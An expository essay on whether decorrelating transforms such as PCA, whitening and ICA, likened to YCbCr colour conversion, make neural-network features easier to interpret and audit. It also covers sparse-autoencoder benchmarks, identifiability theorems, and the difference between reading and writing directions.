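# Decorrelating neural activations: does a YCbCr-like change of basis make learned features easier to audit?

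## What does YCbCr do, and what would match it inside a neural network?

A screen describes each pixel with three numbers, the strengths of its red, green and blue light (R, G and B). YCbCr replaces them with one number for brightness (Y) and two for colour (Cb and Cr). Cb measures how far the blue departs from the brightness, and Cr does the same for the red. Most JPEG photographs and most digital video store colour in this form. The conversion is linear, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, plus a constant. It is useful because R, G and B largely repeat one another, and the conversion removes most of that repetition.

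Neural networks also compute with lists of numbers, but these lists are far longer than three and far harder to read. Researchers audit a network by inspecting those numbers to learn which concepts it has picked up, or whether it has some behaviour that its outputs do not readily reveal. The numbers may be hard to read for the same reason that RGB is wasteful, which is that the information is spread across coordinates that overlap in what they carry. If so, a linear change of coordinates might put each concept on its own axis. How promising that idea is depends on what YCbCr does, which differs a little from its reputation, and on what "easier to audit" means.

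### Brightness and colour in a photograph

The red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. A change in lighting, such as a cloud covering the sun, affects all three. Most surfaces also reflect broad stretches of the spectrum, and a camera's three sensors overlap in the wavelengths they detect. *New Invertible Integer Color Transforms* (Topiwala and Tu, 2003), a proposal to the committee behind the H.264 video standard, reports correlations for 24 Kodak colour photographs of 0.89 between red and green, 0.92 between green and blue, and 0.80 between red and blue. A pixel's green value therefore predicts the other two fairly well.

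For values that run from 0 to 255, *JPEG File Interchange Format, Version 1.02* gives the conversion, with weights from a television standard now known as BT.601:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.5 B − 0.1687 R − 0.3313 G

Cr = 128 + 0.5 R − 0.4187 G − 0.0813 B

The weights for Y add up to one, and the weights in each colour equation add up to zero. A grey pixel, whose R, G and B are equal, therefore has a Y equal to that shared value, and its Cb and Cr are both 128. The colour equations simplify to Cb ≈ 0.564(B − Y) + 128 and Cr ≈ 0.713(R − Y) + 128, where adding 128 avoids negative numbers.

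A pale beige pixel with R = 200, G = 180 and B = 160 has a brightness of 59.8 + 105.7 + 18.2, or about 183.7. Its Cb is 114.6, about 13 below neutral, and its Cr is 139.6, about 12 above. So the pixel is fairly bright, slightly low in blue and slightly high in red. The inverse equations recover the original values (red, for instance, is 183.7 + 1.402 × 11.6 = 200), so apart from rounding, the conversion itself neither loses information nor reduces the amount of data.

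After the conversion, an encoder can save space by keeping Y for every pixel and storing Cb and Cr at lower resolution, because human eyes resolve differences in colour much more coarsely than differences in brightness. This is called chroma subsampling. In the common 4:2:0 scheme, each two-by-two block of pixels keeps four Y values but only one Cb and one Cr, so it needs six numbers instead of twelve, and viewers rarely notice. Subsampling R, G and B directly would work badly, because each carries part of the brightness, and storing any of them at lower resolution would blur edges that the eye can see.

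### Not a rotation, and only roughly decorrelated

Popular accounts often describe YCbCr as a rotation of colour space onto uncorrelated axes, which is a fair first approximation, but its errors matter for the analogy.

A rotation is a change to new perpendicular axes that preserves lengths and angles. The JPEG matrix is not a rotation, because its rows are not all perpendicular. The dot product of the Y and Cb rows is −0.188 and that of the Y and Cr rows is −0.106, where perpendicular rows would give zero. The angles are about 117 and 104 degrees, while Cb and Cr are nearly perpendicular at 88 degrees. As a result, the vector that measures a quantity (its reading direction) differs from the vector that the quantity adds (its writing direction), which will matter a good deal for networks. In a rotation the two would be the same. The reading direction for brightness weights red, green and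 blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, while its writing direction adds the same amount to all three channels, leaving Cb and Cr unchanged.

The JPEG matrix also doesn't fully decorrelate the channels. Full decorrelation requires a linear transform that leaves every pair of channels with zero covariance, where covariance measures how two quantities vary together. The right transform depends on the data, but JPEG uses the same weights for every image. Applied to the Kodak correlations, with the three channels set to equal variance, the matrix separates brightness from colour fairly well, leaving Y correlated with Cb at only −0.12 and with Cr at −0.07. But the two colour axes, Cb and Cr, still correlate at −0.53, so pixels heavy in red tend to be short of blue, as the beige one was.

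Topiwala and Tu also computed the transform that decorrelates those photographs exactly, which statisticians call principal component analysis (PCA) and signal engineers call the Karhunen–Loève transform. It rotates the data to perpendicular, uncorrelated axes ordered by variance. Topiwala and Tu compared transforms by coding gain, which measures in decibels how much a transform reduces error at a given file size. PCA reached 4.96 dB and YCbCr 4.26 dB. In *Lifting-Based Reversible Color Transformations for Image Compression*, Malvar, Sullivan and Srinivasan put their own simpler transform, YCoCg, more than half a decibel above YCbCr, while Topiwala and Tu rank its reversible form well below YCbCr. Both groups had a transform to promote, and the ranking evidently depends on the details of the comparison, but they agree that YCbCr is not the best available decorrelator.

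YCbCr was designed to separate brightness from colour, and the low correlation between Y and the colour axes was a useful by-product. The leading PCA axis for the Kodak photographs weights red, green and blue almost equally, at 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57. Y instead weights green about five times as heavily as blue, because green light contributes far more to how bright a scene looks to a person. The separation also had a commercial purpose, since colour broadcasts had to remain watchable on black-and-white sets, which could show the brightness signal and ignore the rest. Georges Valensi patented a scheme of this kind in 1938. Topiwala and Tu note that this compatibility shaped the older colour transforms much more than digital compression did. The Y axis is therefore meaningful because engineers already knew what brightness was and built an axis to represent it for viewers.

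### The same move inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. An activation is that list for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP layers contain hidden units that each take a weighted sum of the residual stream and apply a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A neuron here means one of these units, or one channel of a vision network, measured after the nonlinearity.

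A basis is a set of axes in which an activation is written as coordinates. Apart from the shift of 128, the two descriptions of the beige pixel are the same colour in two bases. A feature is a direction or small subspace of activation space whose value tracks one concept, such as "this text is in French". Features need not lie along the coordinates a network uses. There is reason to doubt that they do in the residual stream, because layers read and write the stream through matrices. An engineer could in principle rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates.

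The analogy can now be put exactly. Collect a large sample of activations x from one place in the network, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the table of covariances between every pair of coordinates. Choose an invertible matrix M and write each activation in new coordinates:

z = M(x − μ)

The covariance matrix of z is MΣMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. To decorrelate the coordinates of z, we choose M so that every off-diagonal entry of this matrix is zero. A colour x has three coordinates, which the JPEG matrix only approximately decorrelates. In a language model, x may have thousands of coordinates, and the data determine M. The conjecture is that each new coordinate will track a single concept, as Y tracks brightness.

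Under this conjecture, decorrelation would have to produce meaningful axes. It did not do that in YCbCr, where people chose what the axes would mean first. No one can say beforehand what a network's axes should represent, so their meaning would have to come from the statistics of the activations. PCA relies on correlation alone, while independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes on which the value of one coordinate gives no information about the value of another. A network also has no counterpart to the viewer's eye. Chroma subsampling is safe because people have measured what eyes miss, but an auditor has no comparable grounds for treating a low-variance coordinate coarsely, since a behaviour that appears once in a million inputs adds almost no variance.

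A basis may compress activations well, have axes that are easy to describe, or help someone find a hidden behaviour, and these are separate claims. YCbCr works well for compression, and its axes are easy to describe by design. Neither fact is evidence about whether a similar basis would help someone find hidden behaviour in a network.

The main rival to a change of basis is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Most of the field's tests come from work on SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. An encoder maps the activation x to h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of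 h, which pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is its writing direction. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200 active at once. An SAE is not strictly a change of basis, because it usually has more latents than the activation has coordinates and its reconstruction is approximate.

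### What "easier to audit" could mean

SAEBench is a suite of eight measurements for SAEs, but most of them can be applied to any method that represents an activation as a set of coordinates and can reconstruct the activation from them. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated PCA with the suite as a baseline, treating each principal component as a latent.

One of the eight, loss recovered, concerns compression. It measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activation. A score of 0 matches removing the activation, and 1 matches leaving it unchanged. Any invertible change of basis that keeps all its coordinates scores 1, no matter how hard its axes are to interpret, so the score is informative only alongside the number of coordinates the reconstruction used.

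For auditing, the weakest test of an axis is whether a person or a language model can write a plausible description of it from the inputs on which it is most active. This test is easy to pass, because the most extreme examples may be atypical and almost any handful of texts has something in common. A stronger test is whether the description predicts where the axis will be active. SAEBench uses a version of this test, usually called automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent from text that activates it. A judge then sees 14 new sequences, ten random and four from text that activates the latent, and uses the description to decide which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a judge who always answered no would score ten out of 14, or 71%, so the informative range of scores is narrower than 0 to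 100%.

Sparse probing starts from a concept rather than an axis. The experimenter takes labelled texts, such as biographies of nurses and of other people, finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on only those k, and measures its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks with k set to 1, 2 and 5. High accuracy at small k means that a few coordinates are enough to detect the concept. At the middle layer that Karvonen and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, accuracy was only 0.65 with the residual stream's own coordinates and much higher with every SAE.

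A good probe still does not show that an axis isolates its concept. In the Kodak photographs, the green channel correlates with Y at 0.99, so a probe restricted to green would be excellent at telling bright pixels from dark ones. But RGB does not isolate brightness, because red and blue still carry it after green is deleted.

Ablation tests address this by setting chosen latents to zero and measuring what disappears. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for example on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learns gender along with profession. The experimenter zeroes the N latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

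(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier was 60% accurate, the directly trained one was 95% accurate, and ablation raised the biased one to 74%, the SCR score would be (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The experimenter trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and zeroes the N latents that matter most to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If accuracy falls by 25 points for "dentist" and by an average of 2 points for the other professions, the score is 0.23.

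SCR and TPP measure the effect on probes. RAVEL, another test in the suite, measures the effect on the language model's answers. It transfers latent values from Tokyo to Paris and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The remaining two measurements are feature absorption, which counts cases where a general latent such as "starts with S" fails to activate because a more specific latent activates in its place, and unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming the model's other knowledge.

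Some of these instruments are more reliable than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench. One check compared an ordinary SAE with two deliberately broken copies. One copy had a shuffled decoder, so each latent kept its reading direction but wrote in the wrong direction, and the other had random weights.

| Test | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
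|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change description and probing scores, because they use only the reading directions. Random weights also get decent scores on these measures, and in automated interpretability they score about as well as a judge who always says no. Scores on tests that intervene drop sharply when the writing directions are wrong, as they should.

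SCR and TPP have other problems. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to check how well each SAE had recovered them. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs reasonably well, with rank correlations to the true quality between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could at least partly capture. TPP at its usual setting of N = 10 had almost no correlation (−0.03). SCR at N = 10 reached 0.65, but it scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and at N = 500 its correlation reversed to −0.64. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores at N = 500 fell as training continued. The exact figures deserve some caution, because artificial activations may not resemble a language model's and SCR's correlation varied widely between versions of the artificial data. Chanin recommends replacing SCR and TPP with sae-probes, a form of sparse probing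 that covers 113 datasets. The field therefore has dependable tests of whether a concept can be read from features, but rather unreliable tests of whether it is isolated in them, so a claim that a new basis "disentangles" concepts is weak if it rests only on SCR or TPP.

The most demanding test of an auditing tool uses a planted behaviour. One team trains a model to do something it does not readily reveal, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it, with and without the tool. No measurement in SAEBench comes close to this. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all start from labelled examples of the concept, which someone looking for an unknown behaviour does not have. A basis could score well on professions and languages and still leave the auditor with thousands of accurately described axes and no indication of which one to examine.

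## Does removing correlation single out concepts?

Removing correlation does not by itself determine a set of axes, because any layer's activations are uncorrelated in infinitely many coordinate systems. If the network's features vary independently, only one of these systems gives every feature its own axis, ignoring the order, sign and scale of the axes. PCA selects one of the uncorrelated systems by also requiring the axes to be perpendicular and ordered by variance, but neither requirement has anything to do with concepts. ICA requires independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation and determines the axes if the activations meet certain assumptions.

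### Two features that share a coordinate

Imagine a layer that computes only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, for each input, and suppose that two features account for all of their variation. The first has a value s₁ that tracks politeness (positive for polite text, negative for rude text), and the second has a value s₂ that tracks temperature (positive for hot, negative for cold). The two values are independent, and each has mean zero and variance one. The politeness feature adds s₁ × (1, 0) to the activation and the temperature feature adds s₂ × (0.6, 0.8), so

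x₁ = s₁ + 0.6 s₂

x₂ = 0.8 s₂

Both vectors have length one, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The variance of x₁ is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, the variance of x₂ is 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The covariance matrix is therefore

Σ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.51, although politeness and temperature are unrelated. It arises only because the temperature feature contributes to both coordinates.

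PCA looks for the direction along which the activations vary most. For a vector u of length one, the variance along u is uᵀΣu, and calculus shows that this is largest when u satisfies

Σu = λu

Such a vector is an eigenvector of Σ, and the variance along it is the matching eigenvalue λ. Each later principal axis has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated. For example, the covariance between the first two is u₁ᵀΣu₂ = λ₂u₁ᵀu₂, which is zero because the axes are perpendicular.

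In the example the eigenvalues solve λ² − 2λ + 0.64 = 0, which gives 1.6 and 0.4. The axes are (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894). Substituting the features into the new coordinates gives

first principal coordinate = 0.894 (s₁ + s₂)

second principal coordinate = 0.447 (s₁ − s₂)

So the principal axes are the sum and the difference of the features, and each responds equally to both. The brightness and colour axes of YCbCr have much the same form, and the sum is useful there because people care about brightness. But an auditor who wants to measure politeness and temperature separately gets one axis for "polite and hot" and another for "polite but cold". PCA has even made one axis worse, since x₂ responded only to temperature before the change.

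When two independent features have equal variance and writing directions of equal length, PCA returns the sum and difference of those directions whenever the angle between them is not 90 degrees, so the result is not specific to 53 degrees. If the features were perpendicular and had different variances, PCA would recover them exactly. If they were perpendicular and had the same variance, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and every direction would be a principal axis. PCA therefore finds features reliably only when they are perpendicular, uncorrelated and unequal in variance, and the features of a trained network need not meet these conditions.

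Principal components also depend on units of measurement. Doubling x₁ doesn't change the features, but the first principal coordinate now weights s₁ and s₂ roughly 3 to 2 instead of equally. The units in parts of a network are just as arbitrary. An engineer can double a ReLU neuron's output by doubling its incoming weights and bias, then halve its outgoing weights. The network still computes the same function, but the principal components of that layer change.

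### Whitening leaves the rotation open

Whitening removes the differences in variance as well as the correlations. Put the principal axes in the columns of a matrix U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The whitened activation is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

This is the PCA rotation followed by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the covariance matrix of z is the identity I. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) uses this form on language-model activations and adds a small constant to each eigenvalue, because dividing by a standard deviation near zero would be unstable.

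Now apply any further rotation Q to the whitened activations. A rotation matrix satisfies QQᵀ = I, so the new covariance matrix is

Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

Rotating the whitened coordinates leaves them uncorrelated. In the example, whitening gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces s₁ and s₂, while turning them by 10 or 70 degrees produces other mixtures. The covariance matrix is the same every time, so covariances alone cannot identify the angle that recovers s₁ and s₂.

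Symmetric whitening, or ZCA, a common alternative to PCA whitening, also leaves the features mixed. It uses UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which rotates the whitened data back towards the original coordinates. For the two features it yields 0.949 s₁ + 0.316 s₂ and 0.949 s₂ − 0.316 s₁. Each coordinate gets 90% of its variance from one feature, compared with 50% under PCA whitening. ZCA does better here only because the features happen to lie fairly near the original coordinates.

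Whitening leaves a rotation undecided, and the number of free angles grows quickly with the size of the layer. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free angles, about half the n² entries of a general n-by-n matrix. For this reason, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe whitening as solving half of the problem. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so whitening leaves about 2.65 million angles undecided.

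Vision scientists encountered this freedom long before anyone tried to interpret a language model. Sarawatula and Klindt trace the case for whitening to Horace Barlow's 1961 efficient coding theory, which holds that sensory systems reduce redundancy, and to 1990 and 1992 papers in which Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich applied the idea to the retina. But reducing redundancy does not determine which filters the visual system should have. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* explains that PCA and ZCA can both decorrelate an image, but ZCA's added symmetry constraint makes its filters local, so that each responds to a small part of the scene.

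*Natural Image Coding in V1* compares three transforms that remove correlation from colour photographs: one with a random rotation, PCA and ICA. The random filters have no regular structure, except that each responds to a limited range of spatial detail. The PCA filters contrast one colour with another. The ICA filters do too, but they also respond to a particular place and orientation, like simple cells in the primary visual cortex. A person could describe the ICA filters far more easily than the random ones. Yet the shapes of the ICA filters gave no clear advantage in removing redundancy or in coding efficiency, so compression alone would have been little reason to prefer them.

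### What decorrelation saves

Decorrelation does make activations cheaper to store, and the saving is easy to calculate. An encoder has to round each coordinate to a limited set of levels. One extra bit halves the spacing between levels and so cuts the squared error to a quarter. When the levels are fine, the error for a coordinate with variance σ² and b bits is proportional to σ² × 2^(−2b). If the encoder distributes its bits to minimise the total error, that error depends on the geometric mean of the variances, and for a rotation the coding gain is

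coding gain = 10 log₁₀ (geometric mean before / geometric mean after)

The geometric mean of the variances is √(1.36 × 0.64) = 0.933 before PCA and √(1.6 × 0.4) = 0.8 after it, a gain of 0.67 dB. One bit corresponds to about 6.02 dB, so PCA needs 0.11 fewer bits per coordinate for the same error. The total variance is 2 in both cases, but PCA distributes it less evenly, which lowers the product. No rotation can bring the product below the determinant of Σ, which is 0.64, and PCA reaches that limit. The same formula gives 5.0 dB for the Kodak correlations with equal variance in the three channels, close to the 4.96 dB that Topiwala and Tu reported for PCA. The gain is much larger for photographs than for the toy layer because their channels are much more correlated.

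The feature axes have the lowest coding gain of the three bases, even though they are the only basis that separates the two concepts. Both s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, so the geometric mean of their variances is 1. Their writing directions have length 1, so rounding errors in s₁ and s₂ pass into the activation at full size. As a result, the feature axes are 0.30 dB worse than the original coordinates and 0.97 dB worse than PCA.

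This calculation uses variances but ignores the shapes of the distributions. That is a serious omission if features are usually inactive. ICA also gets the information that PCA lacks from these shapes.

### How independence fixes the angle

Zero correlation is weaker than independence, because it rules out only a linear relationship between two quantities. Suppose that each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise equals +4.47 or −4.47 with equal probability, which keeps its variance at one. Most texts then activate neither feature, and most of the rest activate only one. A text that activates only one, such as a polite text that mentions no temperature, makes both principal coordinates nonzero. The second principal coordinate is therefore nonzero in about 10% of all texts but in 99% of texts where the first is nonzero. The two coordinates are still uncorrelated, because the second is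 as likely to be negative as positive whatever the value of the first.

ICA looks for the axes on which this dependence vanishes by using a consequence of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian (a bell curve) than the quantities themselves, so mixtures of features should look more Gaussian than single features. ICA therefore whitens the activations and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

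Excess kurtosis is the traditional measure. For a coordinate y with mean zero and variance one, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E denotes the average. A Gaussian scores zero. Each feature in the example has a fourth power of 400 when active, so its excess kurtosis is 0.05 × 400 − 3 = 17. Hyvärinen and Oja use two rules to work out the kurtosis of a mixture: it adds up across independent quantities, and multiplying a quantity by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. An axis at angle θ from the first feature in whitened space has the coordinate cos θ s₁ + sin θ s₂, whose kurtosis is

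17 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This equals 17 when the axis lines up with a feature and falls to 8.5 at 45 degrees, where PCA whitening puts the axes.

| Axes | What the two coordinates contain | Correlation | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | s₁ + 0.6 s₂; 0.8 s₂ | 0.51 | 10.4; 17 |
| PCA | 0.894 (s₁ + s₂); 0.447 (s₁ − s₂) | 0 | 8.5; 8.5 |
| Symmetric whitening | 0.949 s₁ + 0.316 s₂; 0.949 s₂ − 0.316 s₁ | 0 | 13.9; 13.9 |
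| ICA | s₁; s₂ | 0 | 17; 17 |

The correlation column is the same for the last three sets of axes, but kurtosis singles out the features. Changing the units of x₁ or x₂ would not change what ICA finds, because the activation would still be a linear mixture of the same two features.

Hyvärinen and Oja also explain why seeking non-Gaussian coordinates amounts to seeking independent ones. Mutual information measures how much a set of coordinates reveal about one another, and it is zero when they are independent. Negentropy measures how far a coordinate's entropy, or unpredictability, falls short of a Gaussian's with the same variance. For uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance,

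mutual information = constant − sum of the negentropies

so increasing the total negentropy reduces the dependence by the same amount.

Mutual information also changes the conclusion about compression. Each feature takes only three values, and an ideal code for one feature needs an average of 0.34 bits per text, compared with 0.56 bits for one principal coordinate. Coded separately and without error, the two features need 0.67 bits in total and the two principal coordinates need 1.13. The difference of 0.45 bits is the information that the principal coordinates duplicate. A basis can therefore have the higher coding gain and still need far more bits once the encoder exploits the zeros, so a claim that one basis "compresses better" means little unless it specifies the encoder.

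Kurtosis has weaknesses that matter for rare behaviour. If a feature of this kind is active in a fraction p of inputs, its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. At p = 1/3 this is zero, so kurtosis cannot distinguish the feature from a Gaussian, even though the feature takes only three values. At p = 1/1,000,000 the true excess kurtosis is about a million, but an estimate from a million activations depends on whether the sample includes an active case, and about 37% of such samples include none. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few outliers can dominate the estimate, and they recommend less sensitive measures such as the average of log cosh(y), which grows much more slowly than y⁴. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies that measure to language-model activations. It limits the influence of outliers but cannot recover a feature that is never active in the sample.

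### When the answer is unique

ICA assumes that activations have the form

x = As + μ

where the entries of s are independent sources and each column of the mixing matrix A is the vector that one source adds. The theorem that justifies the method goes back to Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. Suppose there are no more sources than dimensions, the columns of A are linearly independent, and at most one source is Gaussian. Then the distribution of x determines A completely, apart from the order, sign and scale of its columns. Those leftover ambiguities do little harm, since an auditor can reorder or flip the axes freely.

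Suppose the data are white, and the sources s and the coordinates Qs both have independent entries, where Q is a rotation. A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s implies that any source contributing to two independent linear combinations must be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one entry of Qs. At most one source is Gaussian, and because the columns of Q are perpendicular, it has to fill the one entry left over. So Q only reorders the sources and changes some signs.

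The conclusion fails when two or more sources are Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, describes this limit as genuine, not an artefact of the proofs. The joint distribution of independent Gaussians with equal variance is round, so rotating it changes nothing. If politeness and temperature were two such Gaussians, their sum and difference would be just as independent as they are, and no amount of data could show which pair the network used. Forré also proves a version of the result that allows Gaussian noise in the activations, provided no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

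A network's features may not meet these conditions. Many are probably non-Gaussian, because rarely active features are far from Gaussian. Independence is more doubtful, since concepts such as "French" and "Paris" tend to occur together. *Non-independent components analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2024) replaces independence with restrictions on higher-order moments (averages of products of three or more coordinates) and shows that several such restrictions still identify the sources, including in some models where the sources share a fluctuating variance. However, *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources for which knowing the value of one does not change the expected value of another, and finds that non-Gaussianity is then not enough to make the answer unique.

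The limit on the number of sources is also a problem, because a network may have more features than dimensions. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the data can still determine A in that case if no source is Gaussian and no two columns of A are parallel. But even if A is known, a change of basis in n dimensions cannot give more than n independent features their own axes.

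An ICA program returns axes even when its assumptions fail. Hyvärinen and Oja note that these axes are then unusually non-Gaussian directions, like those found by an older technique called projection pursuit. They may still interest an auditor, because a direction that is usually quiet and occasionally very active often responds to something specific. But the uniqueness theorem no longer gives any reason to regard them as the network's features. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees independent sources, which may not match any concept that people have a word for.

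### Measuring a feature and adding it

Suppose that ICA has recovered both features. Their writing directions are the columns of A, (1, 0) for politeness and (0.6, 0.8) for temperature. Their reading directions are the rows of the inverse matrix:

s₁ = x₁ − 0.75 x₂

s₂ = 1.25 x₂

The reading direction for politeness is (1, −0.75), about 37 degrees from its writing direction. The negative weight cancels temperature's contribution to x₁, so the reading direction for politeness is perpendicular to the writing direction for temperature.

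Confusing the reading and writing directions causes errors in measurement and intervention. An auditor who measures politeness along its writing direction gets x₁ = s₁ + 0.6 s₂, so text about hot weather scores as more polite. An auditor who tries to make the model more polite by adding the reading direction, (1, −0.75), to the activation raises s₁ by 1.56 but also lowers s₂ by 0.94, which shifts the text toward cold weather. The shuffled decoders in Chanin's experiments are an extreme version of this second mistake.

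For uncorrelated features with variance one, a simple rule connects the two:

writing direction = Σ × reading direction

Multiplying Σ by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0). After whitening, Σ is the identity matrix, so the two directions are the same, and one set of perpendicular axes works for both reading and writing. But to edit the network's own activations, the auditor must undo the whitening, which makes the directions differ again. Liu and Han therefore keep two matrices, a reading map that turns activations into component scores and a writing map that turns scores back into activations.

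Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much the difference matters in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they calculated the difference Δμ between the average activations of two groups of labelled texts. They then formed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

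where Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. A large λ leaves Δμ nearly unchanged, and a small λ corrects it for other variation in the activations. In the toy layer, comparing polite with rude texts would give a Δμ along (1, 0), the writing direction, and the full correction would turn it to (1, −0.75), the reading direction.

Sadeghi and Becker used each direction to detect the concept in new texts and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. For a fair comparison, they set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. The best direction for detection scored a text with the concept higher than a text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for Δμ. The best directions for steering were much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection shifted the model's answers only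 21 to 64% as much as Δμ did.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better than Δμ, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. The ordering itself was consistent. In a sweep over ten layers of each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best detectors in 59 of 60 cases.

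## Does rotation reveal readable axes in vision networks?

Vision networks are the closest parallel to YCbCr, because they take in colours and an auditor can look at the pictures an axis responds to. Rotation gives readable axes for colour and in a network's first layers, where researchers already knew roughly what to expect. In deeper layers, people find principal components and the directions in a learned dictionary easier to read than single neurons, but a random rotation destroys most of the match between neurons and concepts that people can name.

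### The principal axes of colour

The human eye has three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S). In 1983 Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk applied PCA to cone signals and obtained one axis for brightness and two for colour, roughly red against green and yellow against blue. Daniel Ruderman, Thomas Cronin and Chuan-Chin Chiao found similar axes in 1998, using detailed spectra of natural scenes. After taking logarithms of the cone responses, they obtained axes close to L + M + S, L + M − 2S and L − M.

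The Kodak photographs follow the same pattern. If R, G and B have equal variance, their correlations give these principal axes:

| Axis | Share of variance | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 R + 0.59 G + 0.57 B | 91% | light against dark |
| 0.76 R − 0.09 G − 0.65 B | 7% | red against blue |
| 0.33 R − 0.80 G + 0.50 B | 2% | magenta against green |

These axes are easy to read because their weights follow a simple sign pattern and the three channels already have names. Neither reason has much to do with concepts. When every pair of channels correlates positively, the weights of the leading axis all have the same sign, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Every other principal axis is perpendicular to that one, so its weights must include both signs. With three colour channels, mixed signs represent a contrast between colours. In a layer of 256 positively correlated channels, the same argument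 gives one axis for overall activity and 255 contrasts between large groups of channels, but no reason to expect any of those contrasts to be meaningful.

### Decorrelating the image instead of the network

Researchers often study a neuron through feature visualisation, in which they start with an image of noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the neuron's value. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert got much clearer images by running this search in decorrelated coordinates. They described the image by its spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, and decorrelated its colours.

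This changes the search and leaves the network's basis alone. Write the image as x = Mc, where c holds the decorrelated coordinates, and let g be the gradient of the neuron's value with respect to the pixels. A gradient step in c is proportional to Mᵀg, so the image changes in proportion to

MMᵀg

whereas a search over pixels would change it in proportion to g. If M converts whitened coordinates back into natural images, MMᵀ is the covariance matrix of those images. The search then favours patterns that vary a lot in photographs, such as broad areas of light and shade, over pixel-sized speckle. The neuron still computes the same function of the image.

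What the search runs over has a large effect on the pictures. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) got images that resembled noise when they searched over pixels directly, so they used frequencies of equal energy instead. A clear picture is therefore partly a product of the search, which matters when people judge a basis by looking at such pictures.

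### Early layers, where researchers knew what to expect

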